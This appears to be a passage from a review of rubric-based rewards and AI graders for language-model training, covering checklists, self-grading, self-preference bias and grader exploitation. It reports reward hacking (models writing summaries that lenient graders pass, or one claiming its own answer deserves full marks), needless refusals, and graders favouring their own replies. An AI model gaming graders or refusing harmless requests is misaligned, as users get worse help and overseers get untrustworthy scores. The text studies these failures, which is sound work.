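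The hidden tests also have faults. *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, rates the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Bad tests affect every row of the table, so the differences between rows are more reliable than any single figure. Leaked solutions could matter more, because an agent that remembers the official fix can write it into its rubric. Remembering the fix would also have helped the agent's tests and its own patch, though perhaps not equally.

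### Rules for refusing

An early use of yes/no criteria as a reward was to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI first tried to teach this with human ratings. The resulting model refused every harmless request in their test. Annotators had rated four replies to each request, but only a third of the harmless requests had a low-rated refusal among those replies. The reward model trained on these ratings therefore scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand before they could use the data for a fair comparison.

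Their alternative was to write down the policy and split it into propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" and "Response contains judgmental language". Which ones are desirable depends on the request:

- If a user asks for advice on committing a crime, the ideal reply apologises briefly and declines, without a lecture.
- If a user wants to harm themselves and asks for a method, the reply should decline but also acknowledge how they feel.
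- If a user wants a text about a crime summarised or classified, the model should do it.

A grader estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true of a reply. The reward is then

R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_helpful comes from a reward model that has learned only about helpfulness, and the weights wᵢ can be positive or negative. A short program fits the weights to artificial replies so that an ideal refusal scores above a preachy one, and a preachy one above a reply with the forbidden content. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, which they used to improve the grader's instructions. The grader had to be a strong model. Average accuracy on the propositions was 94% for the largest grader, 75% for the next largest, and 44% for the smallest.

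People on the research team then judged the replies of three large models without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The rules cut needless refusals from 15.3% to 3.0%, but the share of unsafe replies rose from zero to 2.7%. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found unsafe content in 4.0% of replies from the model trained with rules and 0.2% of replies from the model trained with human ratings.

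Mu and colleagues combine the two columns, a and b, into an F₁ score, 2ab / (a + b). The rules score highest at 97.1, followed by helpfulness only at 95.8 and human ratings at 91.7. The score weights unsafe replies and needless refusals about equally. A company worried about a model giving instructions for making weapons could reasonably prefer the model that refuses too often.

Developers can also adjust the balance. In a test on a smaller model, the researchers set large weights by hand. The model became about as safe as one trained with human ratings, and still refused far fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence for control because the researchers changed the model's behaviour by adjusting a few numbers, without collecting new ratings.

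Refusals suit this method because the desired behaviour is easy to state. Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay. They suggested using rules for simpler matters such as slang and leaving qualities such as coherence to human preferences. Maloo later borrowed the propositions for rubrics on professional judgement, along with the idea that a reply must meet certain conditions whatever its other merits.

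### A checklist for every request

OpenAI's propositions covered a few situations. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a separate checklist for each of 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots.

Four small models of up to 7 billion parameters first answered each request. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read the answers, listed the ways in which an answer could fail, and turned these into yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these checklists with ones the same model wrote from the request alone. In a manual check of 50 requests, they preferred the checklists based on sample answers in 56% of cases and the request-only checklists in 38%. They also judged that the answer-based checklists covered more of what mattered, but GPT-4o, which judged a larger set, rated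 them as covering less.

The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. For each yes/no question on the checklist, the 72B model scored both answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores per answer to reduce random variation. If a program could check the question exactly, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, the model also wrote that program, and its result counted for half of the score on that question. An answer's total score was the weighted average of its scores across the checklist.

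The researchers then kept the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one criterion. They trained the model by direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The checklist score determined which answer counted as better, but the size of the difference in scores had no further effect on the training.

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. For the fever question, a model might write that parents should know the warning signs and base the dose on weight, without naming a sign or explaining the calculation. A lenient grader could mark several criteria as met. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking and added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, without unnecessary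 material, and in a suitable tone. This criterion combines at least three requirements, although the researchers wanted their criteria to be atomic.

They compared the result with four other sources of preferences. Two were reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which give an overall score. The other two used the 72B model without a checklist. In one, the model rated each answer on four fixed qualities, such as honesty. In the other, it gave an overall score, again averaged over 25 attempts. The table shows the results for Skywork and for the 72B model's overall scores.

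| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | 72B model, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 79.9 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| InFoBench (requests with several requirements) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general chat) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat, adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 33.4 |

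Checklists were the only method that improved all five results, though the gain on IFEval is tiny by this strict measure (it reaches 2.3 points on a looser one). But the paper's title is too strong, because Skywork did better on both tests of general chat. Checklists seem to help most when a request contains explicit requirements that an answer can miss.

The last column is the best evidence for decomposition because the same grader judged the same kind of answers. In one example where the checklist helped, a user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. Without a checklist, the 72B model gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. When it had to check whether the text was Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0. The program didn't help here because it passed both.

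Checklists were nevertheless worse than Skywork at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. On the safety questions in RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, Skywork was right 93.0% of the time and the checklists 71.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues warn against using their method as a substitute for safety training. A grader that picks the better answer more often therefore does not always train a better model. One possible reason is that a checklist rewards the same few things each time, so the model can learn what they are, whereas Skywork often gave very different scores to answers that differed only in wording.

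The method is slow. Grading all the pairs took about four days on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Using five scores per criterion took less than half the time and worked almost as well on two of the three instruction-following tests.

### Grading an agent's steps

The same approach can reward the steps of a task as well as its result. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to use calendars, databases, email and other tools on 3,000 tasks prepared by their employer, Scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the record of each attempt and judged whether it met each criterion. The reward was the share of essential criteria met, so an agent that completed three of five essential steps got 0.6. Rewarding only complete success would have given zero to more than 85% of attempts, and the model could have learned little from them.

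On MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, the share of tasks on which the agent met at least three quarters of the criteria rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The agent also repeated fewer calls to the same tool, and more often ended the task itself instead of running out of turns. These figures show that training on these tasks helped, but Dumitru and colleagues report no run with a different reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rubrics. Independent results would be useful, because Scale offers the dataset to customers.

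Their sample task shows why it is hard to give credit for steps. A user asks for, among other things, the billing ticket that was resolved earliest and the last login of the person who wrote its first comment. The agent opened ticket 46 instead of the correct one, ticket 48, but then found the first commenter on ticket 46 and looked up that person's login correctly. It would pass a criterion that required only looking up the commenter's login, just as the dose calculation passes when the child's weight is in pounds.

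### Showing the criteria and then withdrawing them

A reward has the same limitation as choosing among drafts, in that it can only reinforce what the model already writes. Many training programs, including those in this section's last two studies, compare replies to the same prompt. If r is a reply's reward, its influence on the training depends on

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

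If all eight replies to the parent omit the urgent signs, no reply scores higher for including them, so the model doesn't learn to include them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, solve this by showing the model the criteria early in training, which they call scaffolding, a term from education for help that a teacher gradually withdraws. In a group of eight replies, the prompt for the first contains the whole rubric, the prompt for the last contains none of it, and the prompts in between contain progressively fewer criteria. With the four fever criteria, the eight prompts would contain 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 of them. Varying the prompts also makes the replies differ, which gives the training program something to compare.

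All these numbers are multiplied by a factor that shrinks during training. If t is the fraction of training completed, the factor is

1 / (1 + exp(125(t − 0.2))).

It falls from above 0.99 at 16% of training to below 0.01 at 24%, so the model spends about three quarters of its training without the criteria. They are still used for grading throughout.

After grading a reply written with the criteria in the prompt, the program adjusts the model as if it had written that reply to the question alone. The model therefore learns to write such replies without being shown the criteria. The final HealthBench score was 56.4 with this method, but 45.7 when the adjustment included the criteria in the prompt. A statistically more correct adjustment scored 44.8, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its greater random variation.

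Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on the other 500. It was also tested on LLMEval-Med, a second test with open-ended medical questions, and MedQA, a multiple-choice exam.

| Training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Rubric as reward only | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Rubric as reward and always in the prompt | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
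| Rubric as reward, gradually withdrawn from the prompt | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 |

A model trained with a rubric can do poorly once the rubric is removed. The model in the third row was given the full rubric throughout training, and on HealthBench it did much worse than a model that was never given it. Zhou and colleagues think such models come to rely on the criteria and attend too little to the question.

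Most of the improvement on HealthBench came from the reward. Gradually withdrawing the criteria added 4.4 points, and 6.9 and 7.8 points for two newer Qwen3 models. The gain shrank to 1.4 points when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was first trained to imitate GPT-4.1's answers, probably because imitation also shows a model replies it wouldn't have written by itself. The larger Qwen3 model scored 61.1, slightly above the 59.8 of OpenAI's o3, but it was trained on thousands of rubrics from the same benchmark, so the score doesn't show that it gives better medical advice.

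Training also affected replies that no rubric covered, which putting the criteria in a prompt would not have done. After training only on medicine, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 71.0 to 68.0 on IFEval and from 37.4 to 35.1 on a test of creative writing.

The most direct test of control was to damage the rubrics on purpose. When the researchers deleted half the criteria at random, the model trained with gradual withdrawal still reached 48.1 on HealthBench. When they reversed the sign of every weight, so that good behaviour lost points and bad behaviour earned them, its score fell to 8.2, far below the 23.4 it had before any training. The model had learned to give worse medical answers because the rubric rewarded them. It scored 61.5 on the multiple-choice exam, almost the same as before training, so it had apparently lost no medical knowledge.

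## When a model grades its own work

The 7-billion-parameter model that learned from checklists had a grader ten times its size. The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a grader, and may let the model grade itself. In that case, the fourth premise, that the grader is independent enough of the model it grades, seems hard to meet.

Self-grading could still work, because checking a criterion is often easier than writing a reply that meets it. A model may not think of the urgent signs when it answers the parent, yet notice they are missing when a criterion mentions them. But checking "Gives the right dose for the child's weight" requires the same knowledge as writing the reply, unless the criterion states the permitted range.

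Suppose that a share e of replies contain a factual mistake. In a share s of those cases the grader has the same false belief and passes the reply, and it overlooks a share m of the remaining mistakes. The share of all replies with an undetected mistake is

e[s + (1 − s)m].

Suppose 10% of a model's replies contain a mistake, and a grader misses 10% of the mistakes that don't come from false beliefs it shares with the writer. If the grader shares none of the writer's false beliefs, it lets through mistakes in 1% of all replies. If it shares the beliefs behind 80% of the mistakes, the figure rises to 8.2%. Grading more carefully hardly helps, since the figure would still be 8% if the grader caught every other mistake. Shared tastes cause similar trouble, because a model that tends to write long replies with many headings may also tend to give them high scores.

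### Four arrangements

How much the grader and writer share depends on how developers set up the grading.

| Grader | What separates it from the writer | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | Nothing | Knowledge, tastes, the user's hints and the reasoning so far |
| The same model in a fresh context | It sees only the question, the reply and the criteria | Knowledge and tastes |
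| A frozen copy from before training | Training changes the writer but not the grader | The knowledge and tastes the model started with |
| A copy with extra information | It has, for example, an expert's rubric or a reference answer | Tastes, and any gaps that the information doesn't fill |

A fresh context can keep a user's wrong suggestion away from the grader, as separate calls did in factored decomposition. Freezing the grader matters only during training, when a grader that changes along with the writer may gradually change its standards. A frozen copy keeps its standards, but also its mistakes. Developers can combine these arrangements, for instance by giving a frozen copy a rubric that the writer never sees.

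### Checking an answer against its question

An early test used the same model to answer questions and, in fresh contexts, to check its answers. In *Mastering the ABCDs of Complex Questions*, Balepur, Huang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 turn a question into claims that the right answer must satisfy. One question asks which American actress, born on December 4, 1964, stars in the film *Chaplin*. The claims are that X is an American actress, that X was born on that date and that X stars in the film. GPT-3.5 answered "Robert Downey Jr." The researchers replaced X with his name and asked the model in separate calls whether each claim was true or false.

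The model correctly rejected the claim that Downey is an American actress and accepted that he stars in the film. It also accepted the wrong birth date, although it gave the right one, April 4, 1965, when asked directly. The true-or-false question evidently made it easier for the model to agree with a mistake it could correct.

The study covered 700 questions, including obscure ones from university quiz competitions. The table gives the average share of claims that GPT-3.5 accepted.

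| Questions | When its answer was right (%) | When its answer was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88.7 | 58.1 |
| HotpotQA, easy | 76.9 | 54.6 |
| HotpotQA, medium | 76.5 | 48.4 |
| Obscure quiz questions | 61.3 | 49.4 |

The gap is smallest on the obscure questions, where the model had the least information and gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. Balepur and colleagues also took 86 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, from TriviaQA and the easy HotpotQA set, and put the correct answer into the claims. The correct answer satisfied more of the claims than the model's own answer in 14 cases and fewer in 16, and they tied in the other 56. So the score seems to measure how much information the model has about a topic more than whether an answer is right. It can be used to warn a user that an answer is doubtful, but it didn't help GPT-3.5 identify the correct one.

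Some errors came from the wording of the claims. GPT-3.5 rejected the claim that the United Arab Emirates "has one tower named Burj Al Arab" because the country has many towers. A better split into claims would have avoided this error.

### Revising an answer

A model can also use its criticisms to rewrite the answer. *RefineBench* (2025) tested this on open-ended requests and scored the results with checklists. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and GPT-5 29.1%. Repeated revision raised Gemini's score by only 1.8% and lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 0.1%. With feedback about what to change, proprietary models and large open models came close to a perfect score within five turns.

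These models could evidently make the necessary changes but had trouble identifying them. If the feedback named the missing checklist items, though, the near-perfect scores mostly show that the models can follow instructions. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may find more of their own omissions.

When a model's work really improves after self-criticism, the criticism may not be the cause. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that gains others had credited to critique could have come from simply prompting the model again. A fair test of a self-written checklist would therefore need to compare it with a second attempt made without one.

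*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also trains small open models to criticise and revise answers, dividing the work into two parts. The first part reads a question and an answer and writes about eight criteria for that answer. The second takes one criterion and returns a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested change and a revised answer. A suggested change might be to add a step that rules out negative values before the conclusion. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, and the researchers kept only those where two other companies' models gave the same score.

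GPT-5 judged 73.2% of the revised answers better than the originals and 6.7% worse. However, the small models had learned to imitate GPT-5's judgements, and GPT-5 judged each revision only on the criterion it was meant to satisfy. If a revision added a missing step but made the answer less clear, the loss of clarity would not count against it. The evidence for the criteria themselves is more independent because it comes from human raters, who gave them 3.97 out of 5 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, compared with 3.33 and 4.03 for a fixed list.

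### A grader that alone sees the criteria

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) combined a frozen copy of the model with extra information. They wanted the model to write better research plans, but testing a plan by running the research is expensive. They used published papers instead, because the researchers who wrote them had already worked out what a good plan for their problem needed.

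For each paper, Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick wrote up to three research goals. Each came with a reference solution and 15 criteria for a plan. Claude 4 Sonnet cut the criteria to 10 and chose the best goal. One goal is to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. About half of its criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The others concern things the goal doesn't mention, such as trying a wide enough variety of uses and deciding when to stop making changes.

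The writer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, saw only the goal. The grader was a frozen copy of the same model, and it also saw the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, it looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any of seven general guidelines that this part broke:

- It meets every part of the criterion.
- It is detailed and specific.
- It has no overlooked flaws.
- It gives good reasons.
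- It is efficient in cost and effort.
- It raises no ethical problems.
- It fits the rest of the plan.

A criterion counted as met only if the list of violated guidelines was empty, so a single violation was enough to fail it. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or lacked the required format. Without a length limit, the plans had grown much longer, since a longer plan has more chances to address a criterion. The grader had also been too lenient, so the researchers told it to list the plan's weaknesses first.

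Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing the model's plans for 100 goals from before and after training, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons. Where all three agreed, the trained model's plan won 31 times and lost twice. The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also considered 84% of the criteria at least necessary for a good plan, so most of the extra information was sound.

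The separate questions show that training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The trained model's plan won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, which here meant avoiding unnecessary steps and complexity.

Grades from Claude 4 Sonnet, which weren't used as the reward, gave an early warning of this during training. The frozen copy's grades for efficiency in cost and effort rose, while Claude's fell. The experts' verdict on feasibility supports Claude's grades. The two models' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 training steps, when the frozen copy's were still rising. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the frozen copy to grade them too highly.

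The researchers used the model from step 100, before this divergence. The gains held up under other graders partly because Claude's scores helped the researchers decide when to stop training. They note that the developer of a leading model would need human experts for that help.

A smaller experiment tested which parts of the grading mattered. Qwen3-4B wrote the plans, and Claude graded the results.

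| Training | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.4 |
| Reward based on the seven guidelines only | 20.9 |
| Reward based on the paper's criteria only | 19.8 |
| Reward based on both | 29.7 |

The 30B model supplied the rewards here, so these runs weren't strictly self-grading. In another run, the 4B model's own grades raised the result from 12.0% to 21.7%, so a small model can learn something from grading itself with a good rubric. The table also suggests that the information in the criteria and the strictness of the guidelines both helped considerably.

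GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet later graded plans in three areas, and scored the trained models' plans 12% to 22% higher than the original model's. The model trained on medical papers also did better on machine learning and on new preprints from other sciences, so it had learned general planning habits. But this panel agreed only weakly with the experts on individual pairs of plans (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance), and Claude had also helped choose the criteria. The expert study is stronger evidence, but it covers only machine learning.

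### Grading without criteria

A model can also learn from its own overall preferences. In *SERL* (2025), one model writes several answers to a request and compares them in pairs. Each answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins, as in Copeland's voting method. A second reward encourages the model's judgements to be consistent with one another. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, about the same as that of Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger.

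A model can therefore improve at general chat without a written list of criteria. But rewarding consistency doesn't make the judgements true, since a judge that always prefers the same wrong dose is perfectly consistent. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how training can make this worse, because a confidently mistaken model gives its own mistake a high reward, which makes the mistake more likely in later answers.

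When a model grades its answers without criteria or a comparison between them, the results can be very strange. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B on 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about itself, such as whether it has feelings, along with moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. In half of the 60 runs, it was simply asked for a rating. In the other half, it was also told that it was in training and could use the reward to shape itself. The rating reply earned a reward only for containing a valid number, so the training didn't directly reward high ratings.

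All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, one wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, while the trained models claimed various identities, including Llama 3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to be conscious, partly because some had begun to answer "yes" to almost any question.

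The ratings contained little information to begin with. Before training, the model gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies to the plain request for a rating, and 42 of those numbers were 9. Small random differences between ratings could therefore decide which answers the training reinforced. Because the model was its own judge, the judge also changed during training, which probably made the runs differ more.

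Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The model was much smaller than the one in the co-scientist study, its grader wasn't frozen, and questions about a chatbot's feelings have no answer key, so the missing criteria may be only one cause of the spread. Still, 60 runs of the same procedure produced 60 different models, and a developer who doesn't specify what makes a good answer can hardly predict which one they will get.

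### Whether criteria reduce self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own work unfairly. A high score for its own reply isn't enough to show this, because the reply may be good or the grader may be lenient with everyone. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) therefore looked at criteria that a reply had failed. They divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

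Twelve models graded their own replies and each other's. Programs had already determined the correct verdicts for two sets of criteria, one about following instructions such as "no commas" and the other about whether code passes certain tests. HealthBench has no such verdicts for these replies, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large models. The last column below shows how many points out of 100 a grader added to its own HealthBench score, after adjusting for its general leniency.

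| Grader | Ratio, code | Ratio, HealthBench | Points added to its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |

On code, eight of the twelve graders clearly favoured themselves, even though each criterion had a definite answer. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of all the code criteria, so its wrong passes were rare despite its very high ratio. Its failures may also have been harder to spot than other models'. When Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15, and gpt-oss-120B's fell to about 1.1 on the hardest code. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect. On following instructions, the ratios were closer to 1,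 and only two were clearly above it.

Pombal and colleagues used the instruction-following test to compare ways of grading. Self-preference was much stronger when a grader chose between its own reply and another model's than when it scored replies separately. Splitting the score by criterion gave no clear further benefit. Self-preference was about as strong when the grader judged each criterion as when it gave one overall figure for the share of criteria met, and showing the criteria one at a time produced slightly more bias than showing them all together. The grader saw the criteria in every version, so the experiment doesn't show whether holistic judgement without them would be more biased.

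On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for negative criteria and for those about communication and emergency referrals, and weaker for those about following instructions. This is a problem for the fever rubric, which gives the most weight to the urgent signs and the dangerous dose. The size of the effect on HealthBench is less certain because the majority vote can be wrong. GPT-5 might correctly credit its own replies for some strengths that the five voters missed.

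A bonus of four or five points could change the ranking when a company compares its model with a competitor's. The same bonus may do less harm in training, where all the replies in a group usually come from one model. If each reply gets the same bonus, it disappears when the training program subtracts the group's average. Leniency towards failures weakens the training signal. Suppose a grader passes 95% of replies that meet a criterion and 10% of those that don't. If self-preference raises that 10% to 20%, the gap shrinks from 85 points to 75, but the better replies still score higher on average. A false belief shared by the grader and the model that wrote the replies is worse, because it can give a wrong reply the higher score.

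A majority vote of models from five families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following test but did not eliminate it, and the quality of the graders mattered more than their variety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also cites evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a panel of the strongest models may be less independent than one would expect from models made by different companies.

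## How training exploits the grader's mistakes

Training changes which replies the grader scores. At first, these are ordinary replies to the parent with the feverish child. After a few hundred rounds, they resemble replies the grader has already rewarded, including any it rewarded by mistake. The fifth premise requires the score to keep working on these later replies, and the grader's accuracy on ordinary replies doesn't show that it will.

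Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies to the parent. Twenty name the signs that need urgent care, 30 say to "watch for warning signs" without naming any, and the other 950 don't mention signs. A careless grader credits all 50 replies that mention signs. It is wrong about only 30 of the 1,000 replies, so its accuracy is 97%. But 60% of the replies it credited didn't deserve credit, and training makes all 50 more likely. If the model ends up writing only replies that earn credit, in the same proportions, the grader's accuracy falls to 40%, although the grader hasn't changed.

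Failing good replies does less damage than passing bad ones. If a grader fails some kind of good reply, the model writes fewer of them and may learn more slowly, but the mistake also becomes rarer. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders' errors, finds that rubric graders mostly err by accepting too much. It also reports that on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 graders ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

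Training can exploit a grader's mistakes even when the model isn't trying to fool the grader. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a model told to write subtly wrong programs wrote mostly correct ones. When it could see the grader's score after each of four revisions, both the score and the real quality of the code went down. The paper concludes that selecting answers by their score misled the graders, while deliberate persuasion did not.

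### A weak grader, a strong grader and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far training exploits such mistakes. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, going through each set five times. In each subject, they did one run with a weak grader and one with a strong grader, keeping all other settings the same. The reward was the weighted share of points, calculated with the first scoring rule applied to the fever rubric.

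The researchers checked the replies with a reference panel of three stronger graders that took no part in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To choose the training graders, they compared several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on replies from the untrained model. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Wrong passes, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong passes, science |
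|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (strong) | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (not used) | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is the model that graded its own research plans in the co-scientist study, where Goel and colleagues also found it too lenient.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the graders' agreement with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1. The panel's members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, about the same as the strong training grader, gpt-oss-120B, which scored 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Some of the strong grader's good results below may therefore be due to strong models' tendency to agree with one another.

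### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected replies to the same 300 test prompts in each subject and looked for criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ wᵢNᵢJᵢ / Σ wᵢNᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i. Nᵢ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. Jᵢ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the latest reply to the parent newly earns credit for the urgent signs (weight 5), body weight (3) and plain language (2), and the panel unanimously rejects only the credit for the urgent signs. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. If even one panel member accepted that credit, the rate would be zero, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard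 their figures as lower bounds.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the new credit was for things that three stronger graders agreed the model hadn't done. This covers only new credit, so most of the model's total points may still have been deserved. The share of undeserved new credit could also rise because real improvements become rarer late in training while the grader keeps making random errors.

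Other measures suggest that the replies did get somewhat worse. With the weak grader, the panel's score for the medical replies rose from 24.6% to about 38% in the first 250 steps, then stopped improving and was 36.0% at step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the model improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7. The paper says it lost a quarter of its gain, but the scores it lists give about a fifth. With the strong grader, the model reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6. Training with the weak grader still left the model better than it started on both measures, but training beyond the first few hundred steps either didn't help or made it slightly worse.

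Training larger models did not change the pattern. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates with the weak grader in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three kinds of mistake

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both the grader and the panel and described in one sentence what the grader had failed to enforce. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented and based on the fever question.

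| Mistake | Share of cases (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | The criterion is "Names the warning signs and explains the dose", and the reply only names the signs |
| Crediting something unstated | 34.6 | The criterion is "Explains that the dose depends on body weight", and the reply says to follow the label |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4 | The criterion asks for the dose of paracetamol, and the reply gives the dose of ibuprofen |

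The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from grading by rubric in general rather than from one model's blind spots. However, GPT-5.4 diagnosed every case, so some of the similarity may come from the way it describes failures.

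The grader's mistakes on compound criteria support the usual advice to make criteria atomic. In nearly a third of all cases, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted just one, even though its instructions said to pass a criterion only if the reply met every part. If the criterion in the table were split in two, the reply would pass one and fail the other, and the grader wouldn't have to apply that instruction.

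Some compound criteria can't be split this way. In one of the paper's examples, the criterion required an explicit distinction between two categories, and a reply could mention both without distinguishing them. Atomic criteria also don't prevent the other two kinds of mistake. "Explains that the dose depends on body weight" already tests a single requirement, but a generous grader can still accept a remark about the label as meeting it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rewrite the criteria and train again, so we don't know how much splitting would help.

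### Deciding when to stop

If quality peaks halfway through training, the developer should stop there. In the runs with the weak grader, the training score was highest at or near the end, so it did not reveal the decline in quality. Checking with a reference panel does reveal it, but requires three expensive models to grade every test reply.

The self-internalisation gap avoids graders altogether by using the probabilities that the model in training assigns to words. The researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten replies to each test question. They then calculate how probable each reply is for the same model with the rubric in view and without it:

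gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric), per token.

A token is a word or piece of a word. If the model gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. The gap shrinks towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, but with the weak grader it levelled off or widened again from the middle of training.

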